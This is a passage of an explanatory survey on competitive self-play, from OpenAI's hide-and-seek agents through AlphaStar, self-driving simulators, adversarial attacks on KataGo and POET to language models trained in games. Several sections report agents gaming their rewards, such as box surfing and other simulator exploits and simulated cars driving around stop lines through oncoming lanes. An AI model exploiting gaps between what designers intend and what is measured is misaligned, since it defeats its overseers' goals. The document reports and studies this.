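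OpenAI concluded that, as simulated worlds grow, competition would scale better than curiosity as a way to produce skills that people find relevant. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because the curious agents lacked a task as well as rivals and so had no reason to build hiding places. A closer test of competition would keep the hiding reward but stop the seekers from learning once they could chase. If the hiders still built forts, the task would explain the forts. Ramp defence depends more clearly on competition, because hiders have no reason to lock up ramps until some seeker has learned to climb them. The later stages are therefore better evidence for the autocurriculum than the forts are.

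### In what sense was the tool use emergent?

The agents received no reward for touching objects, which is chiefly what Baker and colleagues mean by "emergent". Quanta Magazine observes that in most earlier AI work on tools, using the tool was itself the goal, whereas here it was a by-product of hiding and seeking.

But the designers had supplied boxes that could block a view, ramps high enough to get over a wall, and time for the hiders to use them undisturbed. With these tools, forts are a fairly predictable solution in a game about lines of sight, and the researchers did predict them. Locking also removed most of the difficulty of building. A person who barricades a door has to find something heavy enough or wedge it so that it holds, but the agents could lock an object in place in one step, and their opponents could never unlock it. The agents still had to learn which objects to lock,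 where to put them and in what order.

The agents arranged ready-made objects and had no action for cutting, joining or shaping anything. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, therefore overstated the result when he told the magazine that they had taught themselves to make their own tools. Danny Lange of the game company Unity Technologies, who was not involved and found the work impressive, wondered whether such agents might one day invent a ladder, but in this arena they could not have done so however long they trained.

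Box surfing has a better claim to be an invention. The researchers had not foreseen it, and it takes several steps that combine a locked ramp, a loose box and a quirk in how agents move. That quirk is physically impossible outside the simulator. A person standing on a crate and gripping it cannot push it across the room, because the crate pushes back with equal force. They would have to push against the floor or a wall instead. In the simulator, the force that moves an agent has no opposite reaction, so an agent standing on a box and gripping it can move both.

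The training program reinforces any behavior that raises the reward, whether or not the simulator rules behind it match the real world. It therefore treats box surfing the same whether we call it clever tool use or the exploitation of a flaw. The agents found other loopholes too. According to OpenAI, some hiders learned to force ramps out of the play area by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects, and some seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

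The number of stages, six, depended partly on the competition between the agents and partly on which loopholes the designers chose to close. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which learning programs surprised their makers, reports that the first versions of the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to run away forever. The researchers prevented this but left in box surfing, which became stage five. If they had made the agents push against whatever they stood on, surfing would not have worked and the hiders would not have needed a defence against it.

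The agents also surprised Baker and colleagues when the rules changed. One variant added food that the hiders earned reward for eating. To protect it, they learned to build walls around the seekers rather than around the food, which would have been the obvious approach. The seekers are easy to enclose because they cannot move in the preparation phase. This was a good solution that the reward did not specify, and it used the same boxes and locking ability as before.

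Specialists agreed on what had happened but disagreed about its significance. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the work, since self-play had already produced new strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. He was right that the methods weren't new, as OpenAI had largely reused them from its own Dota program. The setting was new because agents altered a physical space and their opponents had to deal with the changes.

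Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart questioned which kind of adaptation the work was meant to imitate. Evolution can fit a creature to one niche, but humans and some other animals can also solve new problems on the spot. The published results look much more like the first kind. The seekers' policy changed over tens of millions of games until they were likely to push ramps against walls; they did not look at a fort and work out what a ramp was for. OpenAI later gave the trained agents five tests, which showed only mixed transfer. Bowen Baker himself called the agents "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

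*AgentGarten* (October 2026) describes a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by foundation models, which are large networks already trained on vast amounts of human data. The agents play from first-person images and keep playbooks in which they reflect on earlier attempts. Like the 2019 agents, they came to use shelters, ramps and counter-strategies, but they did not need tens of millions of games to do so. *AgentGarten* attributes this to the knowledge of objects, tools and geometry that the models gained from training on web data.

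A player that already knows what a ramp is evidently doesn't need long competition to use tools this way. This doesn't diminish the 2019 result, since those agents began with random networks and had no human examples to learn from. Competition gave them a reason to discover such behaviour, whereas it gives the newer agents a reason to apply and refine what people already know about walls and ramps.

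Baker and colleagues described the range of strategies in their hide-and-seek environment as "inherently bounded" and thought that agents were unlikely to get past the six stages unless someone extended it. In the simple version that Chen and colleagues used, the known end point is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither team can gain by changing alone. Once both teams play it, neither has any reason to learn more. Making the arena bigger does not remove such a limit. In *SRL*, agents in a playground twice the size took almost twice as long, with the same computing power, to learn to lock the ramps. They had to travel further to find the ramps, but they still had to learn the same behaviour.

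## What has self-play produced in other games and simulated worlds?

Agents in the hide-and-seek arena probably had little left to discover after the six stages. Other researchers have trained agents against one another in environments with far more to discover, from backgammon to city traffic.

In an early example from 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Two creatures at a time competed for control of a cube in a world with simulated physics, and the more successful ones left offspring with random changes to their bodies and to the circuits that moved them. Some lineages evolved to cover the cube with their bodies, and others to push the rival away. The creatures did not learn during their lives. In self-play by reinforcement learning, by contrast, the body or the set of legal moves usually stays the same and only the policy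 changes.

### The self-play loop

Self-play repeats four steps:

1. **Play.** The current policy plays a batch of games against an opponent.
2. **Update.** The program adjusts the policy according to how much better or worse the results were than expected.
3. **Store.** From time to time it saves a copy of the policy.
4. **Choose.** It picks the next opponent, either the current policy or a stored copy, and starts again.

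The second step explains why the opponent should be about as good as the learner. Suppose that a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the learner wins with probability p. Its expected reward is 2p − 1, so a win exceeds the expectation by 2(1 − p) and a loss falls short of it by 2p. The average squared surprise, a rough measure of how much the games can teach, is

4p(1 − p).

This is 1 when the two sides are equal and about 0.04 when the learner wins one game in a hundred. It is zero against a champion who always wins or an opponent who always loses. Every game then ends as expected whatever the learner tries, so the program cannot learn from the results which moves are better. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make the same point about pitting an untrained agent directly against a grandmaster. A human beginner can learn from a champion by copying or asking questions, but a program that learns only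 from results cannot.

Designs differ most in the fourth step. A learner that plays against only its latest copy may forget how to beat older ones, and strategies it abandoned long ago may work again. According to Leibo and colleagues, successful programs therefore usually also play against a large and varied set of older versions.

### Openings found and dropped

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s, was the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon. The game suits self-play because the dice keep leading even a repetitive player into new positions.

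DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which played Go, and its successor AlphaZero (2018), which also played chess and the Japanese game shogi, began with random play and added search to self-play. Before each move, the program looks ahead through the more promising continuations and usually finds a better move than its network first suggested. The network then learns to suggest that move directly and to predict who will win, which improves the next search. The program therefore learns from every move as well as from the final result.

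During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences in human Go, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. AlphaZero's chess openings also changed, and some that it played most often midway through training had disappeared by the end. Leibo and colleagues presume that AlphaZero dropped these openings because they were inferior, but the same change would appear if it had simply forgotten them. Harmful forgetting is less likely, however, because AlphaZero went on to beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero also surprised people by sacrificing pieces for a better position, which has influenced how professionals play.

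### Choosing the right opponents

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used self-play to teach simulated bodies to sumo wrestle. The bodies were either humanoids with 17 powered joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. A wrestler wins by knocking the other down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. If they draw, both get −1,000.

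Two random humanoids fall over within a few steps, so they have almost no chance of learning to wrestle from the results of their matches. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a reward s for standing and staying near the centre, and gradually replaced it with the competition reward R. The reward at each step was

αs + (1 − α)R,

where R counts only at the end of the match and α falls from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training. The wrestlers then discovered the rest through competition. Some humanoids learned to knock opponents over with their heads, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its rival charged. Other wrestlers, which went on receiving the standing reward throughout, just stood and moved towards the centre, and they lost to those that had trained mostly on winning. Competition could build on basic balance but could not easily have produced it.

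The researchers also varied how far back in training the opponents came from and matched the resulting wrestlers with one another. The table shows how often each type won on average. The rates are mostly below 50% because many matches were draws.

| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Ant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
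| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice of opponents was different for each. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a fair opponent in a small ring because it stays on its feet, while an untrained humanoid falls over, so an agent learns nothing from facing it.

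A learner that beats all its stored past versions can still have no defence against an attack that none of them used. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which played the war-strategy video game StarCraft II, addressed this with a league of agents with different goals. The main agents tried to beat all the others, while agents called exploiters trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

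An exploiter need not be a good all-round player. Suppose a main agent beats all 100 of its past versions but always loses to an early rush that none of them used. An exploiter can beat it by learning only the rush, and once the exploiter joins the pool of opponents, the main agent has a reason to learn a defence. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues credit this variety of opponents with making AlphaStar robust to many strategies, and describe its play as rivalling that of champions. They also cite theoretical results showing that in two-player zero-sum games, suitable choices of which agents play each other, and which of them learn from the games, lead to optimal play in the limit. AlphaStar's agents first learned by imitating human games, though, so its skill did not come from self-play alone.

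### Football and traffic

In 2024, Google DeepMind reported a similar approach with real robots. Small humanoids learned one-against-one football in simulation. They first learned separate skills, such as getting up and scoring, and then played against earlier versions of themselves. The resulting policy ran on the physical robots without further training, which tested the learned skills outside the simulation. It walked 181% faster than a hand-programmed controller.

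A self-play program with a strong record can still have weaknesses. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) examined TiZero, a leading self-play program for simulated football. The method divided the pitch into 160 zones and searched for starting positions where another policy would have done better than TiZero. It found many, including some where TiZero made mistakes involving the offside rule. Sometimes the better policy was an earlier version of TiZero.

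Road users, unlike opponents in the two sports, have their own destinations and all gain from avoiding a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated town, and copies of one small network control them all. Each copy receives its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No driver can see another's weights. The random weights provide some of the variety that AlphaStar got from its exploiters.

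A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The network learns very little from much of this experience, such as driving straight down an empty road, because the outcome matches the critic's prediction. The program therefore discards up to 80% of its experience and trains on the part where outcomes differ more from the predictions.

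The skills developed in stages. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the drivers left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. They all got through reliably only after 100 billion.

The finished policy beat the best specialised programs on three outside driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that five of these collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault. In its own simulated traffic, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, but the comparison favours the policy because every other driver in that simulation was a copy of it with its weights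 set for safety.

AI drivers trained by self-play with copies of themselves may develop habits that nobody else has. For example, self-play can settle on driving on the left or on the right, since both are equally safe if everyone does the same. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions "alien". They trained drivers that were rewarded only for reaching a destination without colliding or leaving the road, and then placed them among recordings of human traffic. The drivers caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios.

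The researchers then trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the self-play policy for departing from what that network would do. The rate of at-fault collisions fell to 0.7%, an improvement that 60 years of simulated driving had not produced on its own. However, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. The recorded drivers could not react to the policy, so it remains uncertain how well it would drive among people who can.

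In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the result. Their models were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard set of routes where Gigaflow scored 93. They also tested 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car facing a stop line on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, although it had priority. Hiding the stop line from the car on the side road changed the outcome only once.

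The cars had evidently learned to avoid each other without learning the rule. This is understandable, because the reward did not include stop lines and all the drivers had learned together. The reward did penalise crossing a red light, but the simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it in the oncoming lane. Like the box surfers in hide-and-seek, they exploited a difference between what the designers intended and what the simulator measured.

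In Gigaflow, pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same equations as cars. The more recent *SHRED* (2026) makes road users differ more realistically by giving each type its own way of moving, its own rewards and its own goals. Companies have also adopted self-play. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that its software trains on difficult encounters this way. A separate safety layer checks the paths the software proposes before the truck follows one. This is a sensible precaution, since the software learns partly by driving among copies of itself, but a vendor's description is not evidence of how well the truck drives.

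### From one game to many

Great skill in one game does not necessarily carry over to another. AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the chess network could not play Go. Gigaflow's policy generalized more broadly, coping with new maps and unfamiliar drivers, but only within the task of driving.

Bansal and colleagues found that their simulated wrestlers' skills partly transferred to a new task. They took a humanoid trained in sumo, removed its opponent and pushed it with a simulated wind. In tests of up to 500 steps, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps in the weakest wind, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned to walk alone. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler had never been trained in wind, but unlike the walker, it had practised staying upright while something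 pushed it. The test shows that the skill carries over to a related task, but not that a rival is the best way to teach it, because there was no comparison with a humanoid trained alone against random pushes.

DeepMind's XLand was a much larger attempt to use multiplayer games to train generally capable agents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built games from simple relations such as seeing a player, holding a cube or being near a sphere. Hide-and-seek, for example, needs only the relation of seeing and its opposite. These relations combine into more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games, which can be competitive, cooperative or a mixture, and each can be set in a huge number of landscapes. A player sees the world from its own position and knows its own goal but not those of the others. A game lasts 900 steps, and the player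 earns a point for each step on which its goal is met.

Most of these games are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from, so the program tests each one before training on it. For example, it can require that the agent beat random play in all ten trial runs but never score more than 450 points. Choosing games this way follows the same principle as choosing an opponent of equal skill. Agents train in populations, and the best one becomes a teacher and an additional opponent or partner for the next generation. The first two generations also practised achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore.

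After five generations, Stooke and colleagues tested the best agent on 11,746 tasks that it had not trained on. It scored at least one point in 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for a person, usually because they required making another player hold something or stand in a certain place. One point out of 900 is a low bar, and a stricter measure compares the agent's score in each game with the best that a mixture of previously trained agents could achieve. The agent reached at least 82% of that score in nine-tenths of the games, and its median was 112%.

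Some of the agent's behaviour was not specific to any game. As a hider, it ran up a ramp and kept to the far side of a platform from the seeker. When it had to reach a raised floor with no ramp, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. The agent may have been looking for a way up, or just had a general habit of moving things when it was stuck. Such a habit would be useful in many games, but it would require less understanding than building a ramp on purpose.

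The agent's failures show the same limit. In a world with a chasm too deep to climb out of, the agent fell in and stayed there, since no training world had contained such a trap. It could not build several ramps in a row. In another task, a second player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent only had to lead it to a particular floor, but it never tried. With thirty minutes of extra training, the agent learned an easier version of this task. On a selection of hand-made tasks, such training raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while agents trained from scratch for the same amount of time reached only 9%. The agent's earlier training was often more useful for learning a new task than for solving it without further training.

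Other players were only part of the reason for this breadth. In a simplified version of the system, removing the filter that selected suitable games reduced performance by about 65%. The designers also supplied the relations that made up both the training games and most of the test games, so an unseen game was usually a new combination of familiar parts. XLand's breadth is therefore best understood as transfer within a large family of related games.

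Its agent can play thousands of games that it has never practised, but its scores compare it only with other trained agents, so they do not show that it plays any game better than a person. AlphaZero, by contrast, far surpassed human players at games it had practised millions of times, without acquiring an ability it could use elsewhere. Playing against an opponent that keeps improving can make an agent extremely good at a game, but how widely the agent can use its skills depends much more on how many different games it has played.

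## Does the escalation go on without limit?

Self-play depends on the assumption that an agent which learns to beat its latest rival also gets better against everyone else. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that starts with rock and always learns the best reply to its own previous version switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats the one before it, so the training record looks like steady progress. But if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, each version averages (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0 against the three possible moves, and after 3,000 changes the agent plays rock, as it did at the start. It also forgets earlier strategies, so it has to relearn rock each time it needs an answer to scissors. Strategies that beat one another in a circle like this are called intransitive.

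Now suppose the agent stores every version and learns the best reply to the whole store. After rock and paper, the store is half rock and half paper. Against it, paper earns an average of 0.5 a game, scissors earns 0 and rock earns −0.5, so the agent adds another paper. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors both earn 1/3. If the agent switches moves whenever two moves tie for best, then after 12 versions the store holds four rocks, five papers and three scissors, and the best reply to it earns only 1/12 a game.

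The newest version still plays a single move, which a rival can easily beat. But a player who picks moves at random from the whole store becomes steadily harder to exploit, as the mixture approaches equal thirds, against which every reply earns 0. Training against past rivals therefore stops the pointless circling, but it also ends the learning.

### Separating skill from cycles

Most games combine real differences in skill with some circling. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any such game can be split into these two parts. If φ(v, w) is agent v's score against agent w, then

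φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w).

f is a rating of each agent's skill, and c is a cyclic part in which each agent's gains against some opponents exactly cancel its losses against others. In a small group, an agent's rating is its average score against the whole group, including itself, and the cyclic part is what remains of the scores after accounting for the ratings.

The table gives an invented example with three agents. Each number is the row agent's wins minus its losses in 100 games.

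| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | −10 | 20 |
| B | −70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 10 | −70 | 0 | −20 |

From the ratings alone, A should beat B by 20, B should beat C by 20, and A should beat C by 40. The actual results differ from these predictions by 50, 50 and −50, which is the pattern of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 50. Self-play that starts at C moves up to B and then to A. But C beats A by 10, so the next step takes the learner back to C, the lowest-rated agent. If the stakes were 30 instead of 50, A would beat C by 10 and self-play would stop at A. Self-play therefore works as long as differences in skill are larger than the cyclic effects.

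Even the ratings depend on who is in the group. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's average to 12.5 and raises B's to 17.5, so B overtakes A although no agent has changed. For this reason, Balduzzi and colleagues compare whole populations, letting each use its best mixture of agents against the other.

Researchers tested several training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and try to win the most areas. The final agent from self-play did worst. Agents trained against mixtures of earlier ones did better, and the best method trained each useful agent only against rivals that it already beat or tied with. This helps keep the population varied. If rock trained to fix its weakness against paper, for example, it would become more like scissors. But when the researchers counted every agent that self-play had produced, self-play slightly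 outperformed the two simpler mixture methods. Much of the advantage over self-play's final agent therefore seems to have come from keeping the old agents.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that how much circling a learner should expect in a game such as chess or Go depends on the level of play. They picture the game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents the number of different strategies at that level that beat one another in circles. The shape is wide in the middle because there are many ways to be a mediocre player. It is narrow at the upper end because few strategies are nearly unbeatable, and at the lower end because losing to almost everything also takes some skill, so few strategies do it.

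"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proved that the middle of a game's skill range can contain an enormous number of strategies that beat one another in a circle. Suppose two players can use their early moves to signal a number to each other before either has won or lost. Each then consults a table, agreed in advance, of which number should beat which, and the designated loser plays to lose. This can produce any pattern of results, including a single circle in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Noughts and crosses allows 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 yes-or-no signals from each player, so it contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play these strategies in earnest, but a learning program can move among weak strategies that no person would try.

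Czarnecki and colleagues tested for the shape in several games. They generated about 1,000 players for each game, mostly by varying how far ahead a search program looked, and included some players that tried to lose. The games that people play for enjoyment showed the expected shape, but Blotto did not, because its circles kept growing as skill increased. They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. Small populations cycled through strategies without settling, but above a critical size almost all populations reached the best strategies. The spinning top also appears in records of human play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where circles were most common at middling skill.

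If the picture is right, a league of varied opponents, like AlphaStar's, matters most in the middle of training, and a program that starts by imitating people can skip some of the widest part. It also implies that the escalation ends, because new strategies run out near the top. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that compounding innovation appears possible only outside two-player zero-sum games.

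### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

The Go program KataGo, which learned mainly by self-play, plays far better than any human, so it ought to be near the narrow top, where weak players have no chance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The attacker began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

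The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The trick worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions a move, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Training this second attacker used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

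The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he or she won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, including with a nine-stone handicap in the program's favour.

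KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues present this circle as evidence against the expectation that play at KataGo's level is mostly free of circles. The result can be reconciled with the spinning top theory, under which circles should disappear near perfect play, because a program can be much better than any human and still be far from perfect. Czarnecki and colleagues also sampled ordinary search programs playing Go on a three-by-three board, and none of those programs was designed to find one opponent's blind spot.

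Self-play exposes only the mistakes that copies of the player can exploit, which is probably why KataGo's blind spot survived training. Its opponents had the same blind spot, and if neither player detects that a ring of stones is in danger, neither attacks it, so the mistake doesn't lose games and training doesn't correct it.

### Can training remove the weakness?

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against one of the improved networks when that network searched 4,096 positions a move.

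Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was a nine-round arms race, in which they repeatedly trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The other was a new program built around a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They tried this because KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, had learned a local test of whether stones were safe that failed for large groups. The table shows how newly trained ring attackers did against each defence.

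| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such practice, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separate attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reduced the success rate of the known ring attack from 70% to 24%, but that result does not show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness because changing the network did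 not remove it, but they have not ruled out a more general fault in deep learning.

The nine-round arms race did not go in circles, since the final defender could still beat all the earlier attackers and the final attacker could beat all the earlier defenders. Yet every attacker used the same trick, varying the size of the ring, its position or the group of stones inside it. A human player who understands one variation can defend against the rest, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. Both sides can therefore keep improving in an arms race while learning little more than variations on one problem.

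Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computing power, or training a program with a varied population instead of copies of itself. These are still only proposals for Go. AlphaStar and the population experiments give some reason to expect that variety would help, though it would take more computing power than ordinary self-play.

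### Worlds that change with the agents

Better opponents can lead agents to explore more of a game, but only within its existing rules. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that agents competing at a fixed task, such as Go or pushing a rival off a pedestal, will never learn to write poetry or invent mathematics. They argue that the environment has to change too.

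POET keeps a collection of obstacle courses, each paired with an agent that is learning to walk across it on two legs. The first course is flat ground. The program then repeats three steps:

1. **Create.** It makes random changes to courses that agents can already handle, discards the results that are too easy or too hard, and keeps the most unusual of the rest.
2. **Train.** Each agent practises on its own course.
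3. **Transfer.** The program tries agents on one another's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The transfers were essential. Some of the courses that POET created and solved were too hard for agents that trained on them from scratch or through a series of courses leading directly towards them. An agent sometimes had to learn on a different kind of terrain first, and nobody could have predicted which kind. The walkers never meet, so POET has no social pressure. The changing terrain pushes them to improve, as a changing rival does in self-play.

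The original POET could vary only a few features, such as stump height and gap width, so it would eventually have run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network to draw much more varied terrain. To recognise new kinds of challenge without defining them beforehand, it counted a course as new if it changed the ranking of the agents. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps.

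To measure this, the program ranks all past and present agents on each course and spreads the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. With five agents, the values are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If a second course gives the same ranking, the distance between the courses is 0, however different they look. If it reverses the ranking, the agents' values differ by 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the distance is √(1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1), or about 1.6. The program therefore ignores cosmetic changes, but it can only detect differences that change how its existing agents rank.

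PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, brings rivalry back. One agent designs an environment, such as a maze, and two others try to solve it. The designer's reward is the second solver's score minus the first's. This difference estimates the first solver's regret, meaning how far it fell short of what was possible. If the second solver scores 8 and the first scores 3, the designer's reward is 5. If the maze is impossible, both solvers score 0 and so the reward is 0. The designer is therefore rewarded most for mazes that can be solved but that the first solver has not yet mastered.

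Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, which applies the same principle to two-player games by choosing the environment and the opponent together. Suppose a strong driver leaves the learner with a regret of 5 on each of two race tracks, while another driver leaves it with 0 on the first and 8 on the second. The strong driver is the harder opponent on average, but the learner has most to gain from racing the other driver on the second track. In Samvelyan's experiments, too, choosing the environment and the opponent separately could miss the most instructive pairing. As training went on, MAESTRO chose race tracks with more sharp turns and laser-tag arenas with more walls.

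### Letting a language model choose the challenges

Win rates can be a poor guide for choosing training tasks, because a team that loses every match scores 0% whether it is hopeless or close to winning. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) instead used a language model that can process video. After each round of training in small StarCraft battles, the model received recordings of the team and recommended the next battle. In one case, the team gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single remaining enemy. The model kept the team on the same battle, and its win rate rose from 0% to about 80%.

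Overall, this method produced better training sequences than score-based methods or the same model working from text alone. Choosing the battles took only about 1% of the training time. A separate program matched each of the model's recommendations to a list of available battles. Because the model did not create new battles, the sequence could not continue indefinitely.

Other systems let language models create the challenges. OMNI-EPIC, which Pantè and colleagues discuss, uses a model to write new environments as code and to judge which ones a person would find interesting. It needs a simulator whose worlds can be programmed. Voyager sets itself goals in an interactive world and saves each skill it learns as code that later skills can use. This library of skills is closer to human cumulative culture than a store of old opponents is.

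These methods address a weakness of the earlier ones, since a maze can be new and solvable without being worth solving. But the model's standard for what is interesting comes from human writing. A system that relies on it may explore what people already care about very efficiently, though it is much less clear that it would recognise a valuable challenge no one has thought of.

### What would count as open-ended?

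*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) cites a proposal by Hughes and colleagues (2024) that an open-ended system should produce things that are learnable as well as new. A process that never repeats itself is easy to build, but an observer may learn nothing from it, as with random static on a screen.

One way to measure this is to show an observer everything the system has produced so far and ask them to predict what comes next. In rock-paper-scissors, an observer who has seen one full circle can predict every later version. Studying static never improves the predictions. An open-ended system would keep surprising the observer, even though studying more of its output would improve their predictions. The result depends on the observer, since box surfing surprised OpenAI's researchers but might not have surprised someone who knew the simulator's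 physics well. A claim of open-endedness has to specify the observer, what counts as a difference, and how long the process ran.

Momennejad and Raileanu propose a stricter definition. They would call a system open-ended if it learns a small set of basic operations, such as comparing or retrieving, and rules for combining them into unlimited solutions across very different worlds. They argue that POET and XLand fall short because their agents mostly reuse whole skills within one family of environments. Reusing basic operations across very different worlds is a demanding test and would be worth measuring. Unlimited combinations are much less impressive, since the single rule "take one more step" already generates infinitely many plans.

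*Enhanced POET* makes the strongest claim to have met the goal. Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced a general measure of whether a system keeps innovating, and they call their results a definitive demonstration of open-endedness. Their system kept inventing and solving varied courses, whereas a self-play program stops innovating once it settles into a cycle or an equilibrium. But every course involved walking across two-dimensional terrain, and a finite run cannot show that innovation would continue indefinitely.

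No system described here has met the stronger standard of producing new, learnable challenges without a fixed end across different kinds of task. Competition alone has worse prospects because the rules of the game limit what rivals can learn from one another, as in hide-and-seek. In Go, that limit is so remote that even superhuman programs have not reached it, but nine further rounds of competition produced only new versions of the same ring.

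## Does competitive self-play make language models better reasoners?

Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including poker guides and worked mathematics solutions, before it plays its first game. Several groups have trained these models against themselves in simple games and then tested them on mathematics and science questions. Scores usually rise, but it is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from competition.

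### One model on both sides

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a negotiation over resources. At each turn the model reads the game state and its role, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training then makes everything the winner wrote more likely, including the reasoning.

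Kuhn poker has three cards. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. A player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so it should fold. Working this out requires a simple comparison of cases, a skill that is also useful in mathematics.

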